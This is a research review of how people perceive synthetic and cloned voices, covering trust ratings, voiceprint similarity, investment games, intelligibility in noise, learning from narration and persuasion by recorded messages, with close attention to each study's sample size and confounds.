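The difference between the human and neural voices was significant and large (d of about 0.85). The neural and standard voices did not differ significantly, but with only about 26 people per voice, the estimate is imprecise (d of about 0.35, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9). The neural voice may have been anywhere from much less trustworthy than the standard one to slightly more trustworthy. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.35 would take about 130 people per voice.

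Do and colleagues suggest that neural speech sounds human enough for an odd pause or stress to stand out. It may also take less effort to follow, which would leave listeners more attention to notice such flaws. They did not test either explanation, and the neural voice's lower score may be due to chance.

Only men rated the human voice as clearly more trustworthy, giving it 4.69, compared with 3.42 for the standard voice and 3.13 for the neural one. Women rated the standard voice highest, at 4.48, but their three scores did not differ significantly. Each average comes from about 13 people, which is a poor basis for the researchers' advice that developers consider the gender of their audience.

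*Voice and Choice* (Maxim, Cooks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human and neural voices also differed in pitch by 79 percent and in pace by 8 percent. If the higher voice was 79 percent above the lower, they were about ten semitones apart, nearly an octave. That approaches the usual gap between men's and women's voices, although both of these voices were female. In the experiment with the Scottish recordings, a pitch shift of 20 hertz was enough to change which voice listeners trusted.

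This is a confound, a second difference that could explain the result. Participants may have trusted the neural voice less because it was synthetic, because of its pitch, or because they preferred that particular woman's way of speaking. Research on pitch is too inconsistent to show whether the mismatch raised or lowered the ratings. Other studies of animated speakers disagree. Maxim and colleagues cite one that found human voices more trustworthy and another that found no difference in trust when the two voices were similarly expressive. When Maxim and colleagues matched a synthetic voice to a human one in pitch, pace and pitch variation, the two had equivalent effects on people's intentions to get screened for cancer.

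The confound weakens the evidence that people trust neural voices less than human ones. The evidence that they trust neural voices less than robotic ones was already weak, because the difference between the neural and standard voices was not statistically significant, and the standard voice was itself a modern product that sounded far more natural than DECtalk.

Support for the exams rose by about two points with all three voices, so the lower trust in the neural voice did not visibly reduce its persuasiveness. However, individual changes varied so much that the margin of error for the difference between any two voices was about two points either way, as large as the increase itself, so the experiment could have missed a substantial advantage for any voice. It also had no group that heard no speech; the researchers instead compared the change on exams with changes on three other topics. Opinions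 on one of those, tuition fees, shifted too.

### What newer voices have changed

The experiments on Watson, Sophia, Vicki and Joanna used voices that developers have since surpassed. Bruder and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones, made in December 2022. Their 75 American listeners heard human and synthetic voices say "Kids are talking by the door" in neutral, happy, sad and angry tones. On a scale from 1 to 7, the human voices averaged 4.28 for attractiveness and the synthetic ones 3.45. Listeners' willingness to interact with the speaker averaged 4.10 for the human voices and 3.49 for the synthetic ones.

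These gaps of 0.8 and 0.6 points are much smaller than the gap of about 2.5 points in liking that Kühne and colleagues found on a scale of the same length. Better software probably explains part of the difference, but the two experiments also used different questions and speakers. Kühne and colleagues had their voices read a robot's lines, which may have made the synthetic ones easier to recognise. When Bruder and colleagues later asked listeners to sort the voices, they mistook 45 percent of the synthetic clips for human speech.

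Listeners gave higher scores to voices that sounded happy and lower scores to those that sounded sad or angry, whether the voice was human or synthetic. Anger lowered the scores of human voices more than those of synthetic ones. Listeners were especially likely to mistake angry synthetic voices for people. The researchers suspect that people still expect machines to sound unemotional.

Listeners disagreed widely about which voices they liked, but each person's ratings were fairly stable. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement between listeners was about 0.2, while agreement between the same listener's two ratings of a clip was above 0.7. A company might therefore please more customers by letting them choose a voice than by picking the one with the best average score.

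Bruder and colleagues did not ask about trustworthiness, although they cite research in which listeners' impressions of attractiveness and trustworthiness were correlated. When Lavan and colleagues asked listeners about it, the newer synthetic voices scored about as high as the human ones or slightly higher. This is further evidence against an uncanny valley, since many of these voices were realistic enough to fool some listeners but not others. However, the voices had been cleaned of obvious flaws, and a less careful user might leave in glitches that listeners find unsettling.

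Listeners can still hear a difference between some newer synthetic voices and human ones, as the low quality ratings in Erscoi and Kinnunen's experiment showed. But the experiment did not measure whether the speaker seemed trustworthy, and listeners don't necessarily distrust a voice that sounds mechanical.

### Whether people act on these impressions

In *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours*, Knight, Lavan and colleagues (2021) used an investment game to test whether a first impression of a voice changes what people do with their money. They recorded a man saying short phrases such as "Hello, it's me" in a cheerful voice and a neutral one. Separate groups of listeners rated the cheerful version 5.29 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the neutral version 4.17, a difference of almost one standard deviation.

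Another 80 people then played 20 rounds with a partner who spoke in one of these two voices. In each round, the player received 10 units of game money and chose how much to invest, with a minimum of 1. The game tripled the investment, so a player who invested 5 units sent the partner 15. A generous partner returned between 120 and 240 percent of the original investment, or 6 to 12 units in this example, so the player always made a profit. A mean partner returned between 0 and 120 percent, so the player usually lost money. The partner was really a computer program. The players believed that their winnings would determine a small bonus.

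Players invested according to how the partner behaved, and the voice had no significant effect. With a generous partner, they invested an average of 7.68 units after hearing the cheerful voice and 7.61 after the neutral one. With an ungenerous partner, the averages were 4.00 and 4.46. A further statistical test strongly supported the explanation that only the partner's behaviour mattered.

The first round is more relevant to a call from a stranger, because players did not yet know how the partner would behave. They invested 6.15 units with the cheerful voice and 5.70 with the neutral one. The difference was not significant, but with 40 people per voice the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Knight and colleagues call the evidence on first-round investments inconclusive. A fraudster who needs only one payment would benefit from the voice even if its influence vanished once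 the victim saw the outcome.

In earlier investment games run by Ilaria Torre, a member of the same team, and her colleagues, players' investments did vary with the partner's accent, pitch and audible smile. In some cases, when a trustworthy-sounding partner behaved meanly, players punished that partner by investing especially little. But the partners in those games spoke longer sentences about the game itself, including promises to return more money, and some had regional accents that carry stereotypes. Knight and colleagues instead used short, neutral phrases and a standard southern English accent. The voice may therefore matter more when it makes a promise sound sincere than when it only gives a greeting. Knight and colleagues' experiment shows that trust ratings can fail to predict behaviour, but it used only human recordings, so it does not show how much money people would risk on a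 modern synthetic voice.

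## Cloned voices and voices that resemble the listener

Unlike a human salesperson, text-to-speech software can copy the voice of anyone who has left a short recording, including the listener. Commercial software can also mix two voices in any proportion, so a company could make its standard voice sound partly like each customer's.

A cloned voice, or one that resembles the listener's, might gain trust in three ways. People may like voices that resemble their own. They may mistake a clone for someone they know, as victims of cloned-voice fraud do. Or a familiar voice may reassure them even when they know that its owner isn't speaking. These explanations are hard to separate, partly because a listener's own voice is both similar and familiar.

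### How software compares voices

A voiceprint is a list of numbers that summarises how a person sounds. Jaggy and colleagues produced theirs with a neural network trained on about 1,000 hours of German speech from some 10,000 people. The network converts a spectrogram of each recording, with a frequency scale that matches the sensitivity of human hearing, into 256 numbers. It learns to give similar numbers to recordings of the same speaker and different numbers to those of different speakers. Many cloning systems feed a voiceprint to text-to-speech software to specify whose voice it should produce.

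To compare two voiceprints, a and b, software treats each as an arrow and measures how closely the arrows point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The similarity score ranges from −1 to 1. If voiceprints had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would each have a length of 5, and their similarity would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. The similarity of (3, 4) and (−4, 3) would be 0.

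This measure matches human judgement only moderately well. Jaggy and colleagues had 94 people rate how different pairs of men sounded in clips of up to five seconds. For the typical listener, the correlation between perceived and measured similarity was 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. In a second experiment it was 0.23. Some of the mismatch arises because people rate inconsistently. When they rated the same pairs twice, the correlation between their two sets of ratings was only 0.57. Correcting for this raises the correlations with measured similarity to 0.48 and 0.31. When listeners compared strangers' voices with their own, the correlation was only 0.11, or 0.15 after correction.

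Studies of "similar" voices may also measure different things if they use different voiceprint software. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, trained voiceprint networks in 35 ways and compared their scores with listeners' ratings of how alike different speakers sounded. A network's accuracy at telling speakers apart was almost unrelated to how well it matched the listeners (a correlation of 0.07). The training rule mattered much more. Two versions of one network had the same 1.47 percent error rate, but one correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.11 and the other at 0.41. Networks that matched listeners poorly tended to spread speakers along many dimensions, whereas people seem to judge similarity along only a few.

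### Whether a clone sounds like its source

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) contains the largest set of human comparisons, with 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners. For each judgement, a listener heard two recordings and said whether the same person was speaking. The voices belonged to 100 American public figures. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "different people" 41 percent of the time.

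Listeners also answered "different people" 31 percent of the time when they heard two real recordings of one speaker made on different occasions, so cloning added only about 10 points to an error that people already make often. In 78 percent of all trials, listeners did not identify the first speaker when asked. Earlier research cited by Tang and Groh found that people are less likely to mistake one speaker for two when they know the voice. A friend or relative might therefore accept a clone that a stranger would reject. Preliminary results from 120 participants, reported by the British security-research centre CREST, also suggest that people may be worse at spotting a fake of a speaker they know.

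The best voiceprint software that Tang and Groh tested explained 61 percent of the non-random variation in listeners' answers. All 11 systems overestimated how similar the closest synthetic matches would sound. At the same high cosine similarity, listeners answered "same person" less often for synthetic voices than for real recordings. A developer who reports only a high similarity score may therefore overstate how convincing a clone is, although nearly all the synthetic voices tested came from one company's software.

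Clones also differ from the voices they copy in ways that affect trust. Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, used three tools to clone the voices of 86 people in the United States who were not native English speakers. On a scale from 1 to 5 for warmth, listeners gave the clones an average of 2.8 and the original recordings 2.4. Listeners also thought the clones sounded more authoritative and more like customer-service agents, and said they would trust the clones more.

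Accent may explain much of this. The clones sounded more like native English speakers than their sources did, and all the listeners spoke only English. Lavan and colleagues, who did not focus on foreign accents, found no significant difference in trustworthiness between clones and human voices. Still, comparing a person with their clone can confuse the effect of resemblance with the effect of a smoother, more standard voice. Comparing the clone with another synthetic voice is a fairer test.

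### Strangers who sound like the listener

Jaggy and colleagues tested the appeal of similar voices without using clones. Each of 93 German participants first recorded five sentences. For each participant, the researchers then picked 100 strangers of the same gender, whose voices ranged from very unlike the participant's to fairly similar. Participants heard a clip of each stranger and rated how likable and trustworthy the speaker sounded.

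Participants gave higher ratings to voices that were more similar to their own. For the typical participant, measured similarity correlated with likability at 0.15 and with trustworthiness at 0.16. On a trustworthiness scale from 0 to 1, the fitted curve predicts a rating about 0.11 points higher for a voice with a cosine similarity of 0.5 than for one with a similarity of 0. The curve steepens as similarity increases, so a very close match might gain more, but the experiment included few such voices. The statistical model explained 19 percent of the variation in ratings, which includes differences in how generously participants rated as well as the effect of similarity.

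Measured similarity predicted trust about as well as it predicted whether listeners thought a voice resembled their own. If people trusted similar voices only because they noticed the resemblance, the link with trust should have been weaker, since other things also affect trust. Listeners may respond to a likeness they don't notice, or the voiceprint may capture something else they like, such as a shared accent, a similar age or a cleaner recording. The researchers selected existing voices instead of altering one voice by degrees, so they could not rule out the second explanation.

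Jaggy and colleagues also tested whether people prefer average voices, as they often prefer average faces. Another 98 participants rated 100 male speakers whose voices ranged from typical to unusual. Typical voices were not rated more likable, and the correlation between typicality and trustworthiness was just 0.04. Earlier studies had found a benefit for average voices, but they made those voices by blending recordings. Jaggy and colleagues note that blending also removes roughness, and listeners may have liked the smoother sound.

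### Sales pitches and crowdfunding

A marketing study reported in June 2026 found that investors on the television show *Shark Tank* were more likely to fund entrepreneurs whose voices resembled their own. Kimberly Hyun and her co-authors analysed more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons of the show, according to the University of Cincinnati's *UC research*. That is about 500 pitches a season, far more than the show broadcasts, so the figure probably counts each pitch once for every investor who heard it.

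Hyun measured timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and loudness. *A Threat or a Promise?*, her 2023 dissertation and an earlier version of the work, describes the measure, which uses a standard set of numbers that summarise how a sound's energy is distributed across frequencies. These numbers come from a fixed formula, unlike a voiceprint, which comes from a trained network.

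The second part of the study covers campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter (2,791 in the dissertation). Hyun had no recordings of the backers, so she measured how close each campaign speaker's voice was to the average of a large sample of voices. Campaigns whose speakers had more average voices raised more money and succeeded more often. The link was weaker for projects that Kickstarter's staff had endorsed, which suggests that the voice matters most when people have little other information. The university's announcement says that average voices boosted the success rate "by hundreds of dollars per contributor", which confuses a rate with a sum of money, so the figure can't be used as an effect size.

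In both data sets, people with different voices may also have differed in other ways. An entrepreneur who sounds like an investor may come from the same region or social class, and a campaign with an average-sounding narrator may have hired a professional. Hyun told the magazine Nautilus (*The Dangers of AI Voice Clones*, 2026) that the team had controlled for gender and pitch. Accent, fluency and recording quality remain possible explanations.

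The team's experiments, four in the published paper and five in the dissertation, address the question more directly. Participants heard advertisements or recommendations in human or AI voices. They trusted speakers more when the voices resembled their own, and were more likely to accept those speakers' recommendations. The dissertation's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. None of the AI voices was an exact copy of a participant's voice, and Hyun suspects that a closer match could seem creepy.

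The Kickstarter result can be reconciled with Jaggy and colleagues' finding on average voices, though the two appear to conflict. Most people's voices are slightly more similar to an average voice than to an unusual one. If similarity has only a small effect on trust, the benefit an average voice gains from it would be even smaller, and a study with 98 raters could easily miss it. About half of those raters were also women comparing male speakers' voices with their own. With thousands of campaigns, the Kickstarter study might detect a benefit that small, but its result might only reflect that professional narrators tend to have average voices.

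### Playing for money against one's own voice

Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2024), in *Digital Lyrebirds*, gave people a synthetic partner that spoke in a clone of each participant's own voice. In this version of the investment game, players could keep $1.25 or stake all of it on a partner who might take everything. They chose only once, so the result reflects trust before they had seen how the partner behaved.

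The team's earlier conference paper, *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (2022), describes the first experiment in detail. The 1,118 participants, from the United States and Canada, called a phone number and read a consent statement aloud. Software used some of these recordings to clone the participants' voices within minutes. Before choosing, participants received no message, a written message, a message in a standard male synthetic voice, or a message in their own cloned voice. Most of the messages were promises to play fair.

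Overall, 75.4 percent of participants staked their money. Combined with the paper's regression results, that figure implies the following approximate rates.

| Message from the partner | Share who staked their money |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Written | 83% |
| Standard synthetic voice | 79% |
| Clone of the participant's voice | 86% |

The cloned voice scored about 7 points higher than the standard voice, a statistically significant difference. Its lead over the written message was not significant, so a company that wanted to earn trust might have done nearly as well with a written message.

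The standard voice was also always male, so women heard a partner of their own gender only when they heard the clone. Schanke and colleagues ran a follow-up with 666 people that added voices drawn at random from a speech collection. Clones were closer to participants' own voices in pitch, roughness and two measures of steadiness, and participants were more willing to trust voices closer to their own. But a random voice will often be of the other gender, and pitch was part of the measure, so shared gender could still explain some of the effect. In the journal version, Schanke and colleagues attribute the effect at least partly to participants feeling that the partner is similar to them.

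Participants in the disclosure condition learned before choosing that their partner was an AI. This made no difference overall, as 75 percent staked their money both in this group and in the group that wasn't told. The highest rate, 89.5 percent, came from people who heard a clone of their own voice and knew that an AI was speaking. *Digital Lyrebirds* likewise reports no evidence that disclosure weakened the clone's effect.

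But the first experiment was too small to show that disclosure leaves the effect intact. With about 110 people in each voice condition, the margin of error on any change in the clone's advantage was about 14 points either way, twice the advantage itself. People may also have already guessed most of what the notice told them, because the researchers built the clones from telephone recordings and describe them as rough and not very lifelike. According to the journal version, better audio increased the clone's effect, so a modern clone might gain more trust than these did.

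Another limit, which Eyal Zamir points out in a 2024 review of the paper for the legal journal Jotwell, is that the notice identified the partner as a bot but didn't disclose that it was imitating the participant's voice. People might react quite differently to learning that a company had copied their voice to win them over.

### Similarity, familiarity and mistaken identity

A clone of someone else's voice can sound familiar to listeners without sounding like them. In *What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice*, Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving an animated character a familiar voice brought participants' ratings of the character closer to their ratings of the real person. Seventeen students heard the character speak in a clone of their lecturer's voice and in an unfamiliar voice. In a follow-up, 65 people heard it speak in the voice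 of an online content creator they followed.

It mostly did not. In the first study, ratings moved closer for likability and agreeableness. In the follow-up, only extraversion changed significantly (p = .041); trust did not. If the eight outcomes were independent, a 5 percent threshold would produce at least one significant result by chance about a third of the time. Many participants recognised the creator's voice but complained about the character's stiff face and artificial speech. The measure was also indirect, since a character can inspire more trust without resembling the real person more closely.

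The designs differ in which explanation they can test.

| Design | Similarity to oneself | Mistaken identity | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaggy and colleagues: real strangers | Tested | Unlikely | Possible, because one's own voice is familiar |
| Hyun: similar-sounding speakers | Tested | Unlikely | Possible, for the same reason |
| Schanke and colleagues: clone of the participant | Tested | Unlikely | Possible, for the same reason |
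| Kuch and colleagues: clone of a known person, on an animated character | Not tested | Unlikely, because the character is visible | Tested |
| Tang and Groh: clone compared with its source | Not tested | Tested, but without measuring trust | Not tested |

None of these experiments measures how much more listeners trust a cloned voice when they believe a friend or relative is speaking. Measuring this would require comparing how listeners respond to the same request from the cloned voice, the real person and a stranger.

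Researchers also disagree about why people favour voices like their own. Jaggy and colleagues suggest that people think well of themselves and extend that good opinion to anyone who resembles them. Hyun suggests that a voice like one's own sounds familiar and therefore safe. Comparing clones of participants with clones of their relatives can help separate these explanations, because a relative's voice is familiar but usually less similar. In a 2026 study by Mogi and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, people engaged more with a clone of their own voice, and disclosed more to it, than with clones of relatives or strangers. Familiarity alone does not obviously explain this result, since a recording of a relative sounds at least as natural to people as a recording of themselves.

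## Understanding and remembering synthetic speech

Trust in a voice makes little difference if listeners can't follow or remember the message. Early synthetic speech was hard to make out, and people remembered less of it than of human speech even when they could recognise the words. People now learn about as well from short lessons in newer synthetic voices as from lessons in human voices, and in background noise recent voice clones are easier to understand than the people they copy. Human narrators may still have an advantage with stories and advertisements.

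Four measures are easy to confuse. Intelligibility is the share of words that listeners can repeat or write down. Comprehension is whether they understand the meaning, which researchers test by asking questions about a passage or asking whether a sentence is true. Immediate recall is what listeners can reproduce within minutes, and delayed recall is what they remember after days or weeks. A student could write down every word of a sentence about compound interest without understanding it, or understand it and forget it within days.

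### Why early synthetic speech was hard to remember

Human speech gives several cues to each sound, so a listener who misses one can rely on another. Rule-based software such as DECtalk supplied fewer. Winters and Pisoni (2004), in *Perception and Comprehension of Synthetic Speech*, describe an experiment in which people heard the first 50 milliseconds of a word, then the first 100, and so on until they could identify it. On average, they needed to hear 361 milliseconds of a word from a human speaker and 417 from DECtalk.

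The extra work matters because working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it, has limited room. According to the "effortfulness hypothesis", attention that listeners use to work out the sounds is unavailable for storing the content. *Effects of Speech Clarity on Recognition Memory for Spoken Sentences* describes a test in which older adults recalled the last three words of a running list. They nearly always got the final word right, so they evidently heard each word correctly. But those with poor hearing remembered fewer of the earlier words when the list was unpredictable than when each word followed naturally from the ones before it.

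Luce, Feustel and Pisoni (*Capacity demands in short-term memory for synthetic and natural speech*, 1983) tested whether synthetic speech takes up more short-term memory than natural speech. Participants read and memorised zero, three or six digits, then heard 15 one-syllable words spoken either by a person or by MITalk, a rule-based system. Afterwards they recalled the digits in order and the words in any order. They recalled fewer of the synthetic words and more often reported words that had not been on the list. When they had six digits to remember, they also made more mistakes on the digits if the words were synthetic. They had read the digits, so they could not have misheard them. Decoding the synthetic voice was probably taking up memory that they needed for the digits.

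Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. When the researchers varied the pace from one word every five seconds to one every second, people recalled fewer synthetic words than human ones at every pace, but the gap did not widen as the words came faster. If listeners lacked the capacity to process synthetic speech, the gap should have been widest for the fastest lists. In a third experiment, people recalled lists in order, and the human voice's advantage was largest for the earliest words. Luce and colleagues inferred that later synthetic words took up capacity that people needed to remember the earlier ones. Winters and Pisoni report that Luce and Pisoni then tested this idea by combining five human and five synthetic words in one list. Synthetic words at the end did not harm memory for the words before them, and the human voice's advantage for early words did not reappear.

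In a stricter test, Luce and Pisoni made new lists from words that listeners had identified correctly more than 98 percent of the time. People still remembered the words spoken by a human better, but only those in the second, third and fifth of ten positions on the list. Noise can have a similar effect. *Exploring short-term memory and listening effort in two-talker conversations* describes an experiment in which mild noise made people forget more of a list of syllables, even though they could still make them out.

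Later synthetic voices also took effort to listen to. People reacted more slowly on a second task while listening to synthetic voices from a 2011 contest, according to *The impact of speech type on listening effort and intelligibility*. Those voices still predate neural TTS.

### Understanding whole passages

Tests that use lists of unrelated words make synthetic speech seem harder to understand than it is in ordinary use, because the rest of a sentence helps listeners identify each word. In one experiment that Winters and Pisoni review, adults identified 78 percent of DECtalk's words when they heard them singly and 96.7 percent in sentences. With a human voice, they identified about 99 percent either way. Context helps only if the sentence makes sense. In another experiment, listeners correctly transcribed 93 percent of MITalk's words in ordinary sentences but only 79 percent in grammatical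 nonsense, while their accuracy with a human voice fell only from 99 to 97 percent.

Pisoni and Hunnicutt (1980) tested comprehension of longer passages. Some participants read the passages, and others heard them from a human speaker or from MITalk. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions they answered correctly.

| Format | First half of the experiment | Second half |
|---|---|---|
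| Reading | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| Human voice | 65.6 | 68.5 |
| MITalk | 64.1 | 74.8 |

People who heard MITalk did as well at first as those who heard a human speaker, and better by the end, but the researchers did not test whether the improvement was statistically significant.

Such scores don't show how hard people worked to answer. In an earlier experiment, listeners could replay parts of a passage and take as long as they liked. They answered as many questions correctly with a synthetic voice as with a human one, but they took longer. People also took longer to judge whether short sentences were true when the sentences were produced by the DECtalk synthesizer. A listener who couldn't pause a phone call or a broadcast might therefore have missed more than the replay experiment suggests.

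People quickly get better at understanding a synthetic voice with practice. In one study, teenagers heard a synthetic voice speak three sentences three times each, and the experimenter repeated every sentence aloud. The teenagers then transcribed an average of 9.1 of the 14 syllables in two new sentences, compared with 3.8 for untrained listeners. In another study, people who had trained for eight days still understood the voice better six months later. Many experiments use voices that are new to the participants, so their results probably underestimate how well a blind person follows a familiar screen reader.

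### The voice principle

According to the "voice principle", which comes from research on lessons with pictures and narration, people learn better from a human voice than from a machine voice. In one of the founding experiments, Mayer, Sobko and Mautone (2003) showed students a narrated animation about how lightning forms, then tested how well they remembered the lesson (retention) and could apply it to a new problem (transfer). Students who heard a human narrator did better on the transfer test than those who heard a synthetic one, and they rated the speaker more favourably.

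Atkinson, Mayer and Merrill (2005) also found better transfer with a human voice in mathematics lessons, both in a laboratory and in a school. Davis, Vincent and Park (2019) review both studies in *Reconsidering the Voice Principle with Non-native Language Speakers* and report that Mayer later put the advantage of a human voice at d = 0.74 across five experiments, which is close to a large effect.

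Mayer and colleagues explain the principle by "social agency theory". A human voice is a social cue that leads learners to treat the lesson as a conversation, so they try harder to understand it. On this view, people learn less from a synthetic voice because they make less effort. The memory experiments suggest instead that they have less capacity to spare. Atkinson and colleagues asked learners how difficult the lesson was and found no significant difference between the voices. That slightly favours the social explanation, but a difficulty rating is a crude measure of mental effort.

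In the other lightning experiment, students did better on the transfer test when a human narrator had a standard accent rather than a foreign one. Unfamiliar pronunciation may therefore explain part of the machine voice's disadvantage.

One of the five experiments behind Mayer's estimate also only partly supports the principle. Mayer and DaPra (2012) found no significant difference in retention or transfer between human and synthetic voices overall. An on-screen character that gestured and moved like a person improved transfer, but only when it spoke in a human voice.

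### Lessons with newer voices

Craig and Schroeder (2017) suspected that the voice principle came from testing old software. They compared a human voice with two synthetic ones, one from a Microsoft engine typical of the early 2000s and one from NeoSpeech, a more natural-sounding commercial product. Retention did not differ significantly between the voices. On the transfer test, learners who heard NeoSpeech did better than those who heard the human voice (d = 0.54) and those who heard the older engine (d = 0.41).

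Craig and Schroeder proposed that voice may matter less for learning now that software has improved, but their results only partly support this explanation. NeoSpeech's lead over the human voice was larger than its lead over the old engine, so the human voice probably had the lowest average of the three. The experiment therefore failed to reproduce the voice principle even with the older kind of software that had inspired it. Better technology can't explain that failure, though a different lesson, different learners or chance might.

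Later experiments also found little difference in learning. Craig and Schroeder repeated the comparison in *Text-to-Speech Software and Learning* (2019), using an animation without an on-screen character, and got similar results. *How we trust, perceive, and learn from virtual humans* (Chiou, Schroeder and Craig, 2020) describes an online experiment in which the choice between a human voice, NeoSpeech and the Microsoft engine did not significantly affect learning.

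Davis and colleagues had 172 non-native English speakers listen to a modern synthetic voice, a human voice with strong prosody or a human voice with weak prosody. Retention did not differ significantly between the voices, but with about 57 people per voice, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for the human voices.

Participants rated the human voice with weak prosody above the synthetic voice on four of seven scales, but they rated the more expressive human voice above the synthetic one on only one scale. Davis and colleagues note that people process intonation less efficiently in a foreign language, so an expressive delivery that helps native speakers may burden other listeners. A company choosing a narrator for an international audience can't assume that the most expressive voice will work best.

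These experiments provide no consistent evidence that human voices still improve retention or transfer. They are less informative about delayed recall. In the lightning experiments, for example, students took the tests after watching the animation, so the tests would not have detected a benefit that appeared only weeks later.

### Advertisements and audiobooks

A lesson can succeed with a neutral delivery, but an advertisement or a novel also has to hold the listener's attention. In *Effectiveness, attention, and recall of human and artificial voices in an advertising story*, Emma Rodero (2017) found that listeners paid more attention to human voices and remembered more. Rodero and Ignacio Lucas (2021) found the same in *Synthetic versus human voices in audiobooks*, which measured both physiological responses and recall. Listeners also formed more mental images, felt more absorbed in the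 story and responded more emotionally when a person narrated it. Rodero and Lucas call this the "human emotional intimacy effect".

The results may differ from those of the lesson experiments because of the material. A story depends on changes of tone that signal fear, irony or a new speaker, and synthetic voices of that period handled prosody poorly. If flat delivery let listeners' attention wander, they would have remembered less even if they understood every word. If so, the human advantage should shrink as synthetic prosody improves. Both studies predate the voices that Bruder and colleagues generated in December 2022, so they can't show how much of the advantage remains.

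### Clones in background noise

Human speakers no longer have a general advantage in intelligibility. For *Voice clones are easier to understand in noise than their human originals*, Adank and Wang (2026) cloned ten speakers from different regions of England, using ElevenLabs software and nearly six minutes of speech from each person. They mixed the human and cloned sentences with steady noise that masks speech. The speech ranged from about twice the power of the noise at the easiest setting to a quarter of its power at the hardest.

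Eighty native speakers of British English, aged 18 to 35, listened through wired headphones and typed what they heard. They identified 67.5 percent of the clones' words and 54.1 percent of the human speakers' words, and the gap was similar at all four noise levels. According to *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* (Dolan, 2026), Adank had expected the clones to be harder to understand. The clones also did better with elderly listeners, with Americans and through a filter that imitates a cochlear implant.

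When participants heard a person and a voice clone say the same sentence, they correctly identified the person 70.4 percent of the time. A synthetic voice can therefore be easier to understand than a human one and still sound artificial.

Adank and Wang have not established why the clones were clearer. Human voices waver slightly in pitch and loudness, and the clones wavered less, which may make them easier to separate from noise. A more standard accent is an unlikely explanation. Although Zhou and colleagues had found that cloning weakened foreign accents, listeners here rated the clones' regional accents as slightly stronger than the originals'.

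Research on voice disorders also suggests that cloning smooths out irregularities. Pasquale Bottalico and colleagues cloned the voices of six healthy speakers and six with dysphonia, which makes a voice rough, strained or breathy. Listeners understood the clones of the dysphonic voices better than the real ones in noise, according to the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026). Clearer clones could help people who need a device to speak for them, although a smoother voice may sound less like their own.

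In quiet surroundings, people already understand nearly every word a healthy human speaker says, so a clone can't be much easier to understand. Adank and Wang tested scripted sentences in one kind of steady noise, which differs from casual conversation in a busy restaurant. They also measured only whether people could identify the words. If hard listening uses up memory, people in a noisy room should remember more from a clone than from the person it copies, but the experiment did not test this.

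### Why better recall need not mean more persuasion

An advertisement can be memorable because it is absurd and still win no customers. Clear speech makes it easier for listeners to judge an argument, so they can appreciate a strong one or notice flaws in a weak one that a muffled voice might have hidden. A clearer voice could therefore make a bad sales pitch less persuasive.

Participants in *How we trust, perceive, and learn from virtual humans* learned about equally well from all three voices, but the voice affected how much they trusted the speaker. People can learn how something works from a narrator they don't much trust, especially when they have no reason to suspect deception. When someone appeals for money or votes, listeners must also rely on the speaker's honesty, so voices that teach equally well may not be equally persuasive.

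A memory test can also miss persuasion, because people sometimes keep an opinion after forgetting the arguments that led them to it. Someone might decide against a product because of a radio report, forget the report within a month and still avoid the product. That person would fail a recall test even though the report had changed their behavior.

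## Persuasion by recorded messages

Recorded messages are the simplest way to test whether a synthetic voice persuades, because the script stays the same when the speaker changes. In most of these experiments, listeners liked the human speaker better but ended up with similar opinions or intentions whichever voice they heard. Few of the experiments were large enough to rule out synthetic voices being modestly less persuasive, and in one early experiment a human voice persuaded people more.

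### DECtalk against a human speaker

The best-known test dates from the era of rule-based speech synthesis. In *The persuasiveness of synthetic speech versus human speech*, Stern, Mullennix and colleagues (1999) surveyed the attitudes of 193 people, then played each of them a persuasive appeal in one of three randomly assigned voices: a taped human voice, DECtalk, or a lower-quality synthesiser called Monologue. Afterwards, participants took a second attitude survey and rated the voice, the speaker and the message.

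Participants generally rated the human voice more favourably than the synthetic ones, and they thought better of the speaker when the voice was human. But the researchers found no evidence that the type of voice affected how participants judged the message or how much it persuaded them.

If the groups were equal, each had about 64 people, enough to detect a difference of d = 0.5 between two voices with 80 percent power. Combining the two synthetic groups would lower the detectable difference to about 0.43. Adjusting for the first survey could help more, because much of the variation in people's final opinions existed before they heard anything. If answers to the two surveys correlated at 0.7, which is only a plausible guess, the adjustment would shrink the standard deviation to √(1 − 0.7²), or 71 percent of its original size, and lower the detectable difference between two voices to about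 0.35.

If the human speaker had shifted opinions by 0.5 standard deviations and DECtalk by only 0.2, less than half as much, the study would still have missed the difference about 60 percent of the time without the adjustment and a third of the time with it. The result is therefore good evidence only against a near-total loss of persuasiveness.

The same group got a different result in *Effects of perceived disability on persuasiveness of computer-synthesized speech* (2002), in which participants watched an actor deliver an appeal either in normal speech or through a speech synthesiser. Normal speech was more persuasive, but its advantage shrank when the actor appeared to have a speech disability. Since the synthesiser was the same in both cases, part of its disadvantage must have come from what viewers thought of the person using it. Someone who can talk but uses a machine instead may seem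 odd or evasive. People listening to a tape don't see anyone making that choice, which may be why the 1999 experiment found no disadvantage.

*Persuasive Synthetic Speech* (Dubiel, Oplustil Gallegos and colleagues, 2020) describes a further experiment by Stern's group, from 2004, whose results also favoured the human voice. In a later experiment that the paper describes, listeners who knew that the synthetic speech came from a computer rated it almost as highly as human speech.

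### A health message in matched voices

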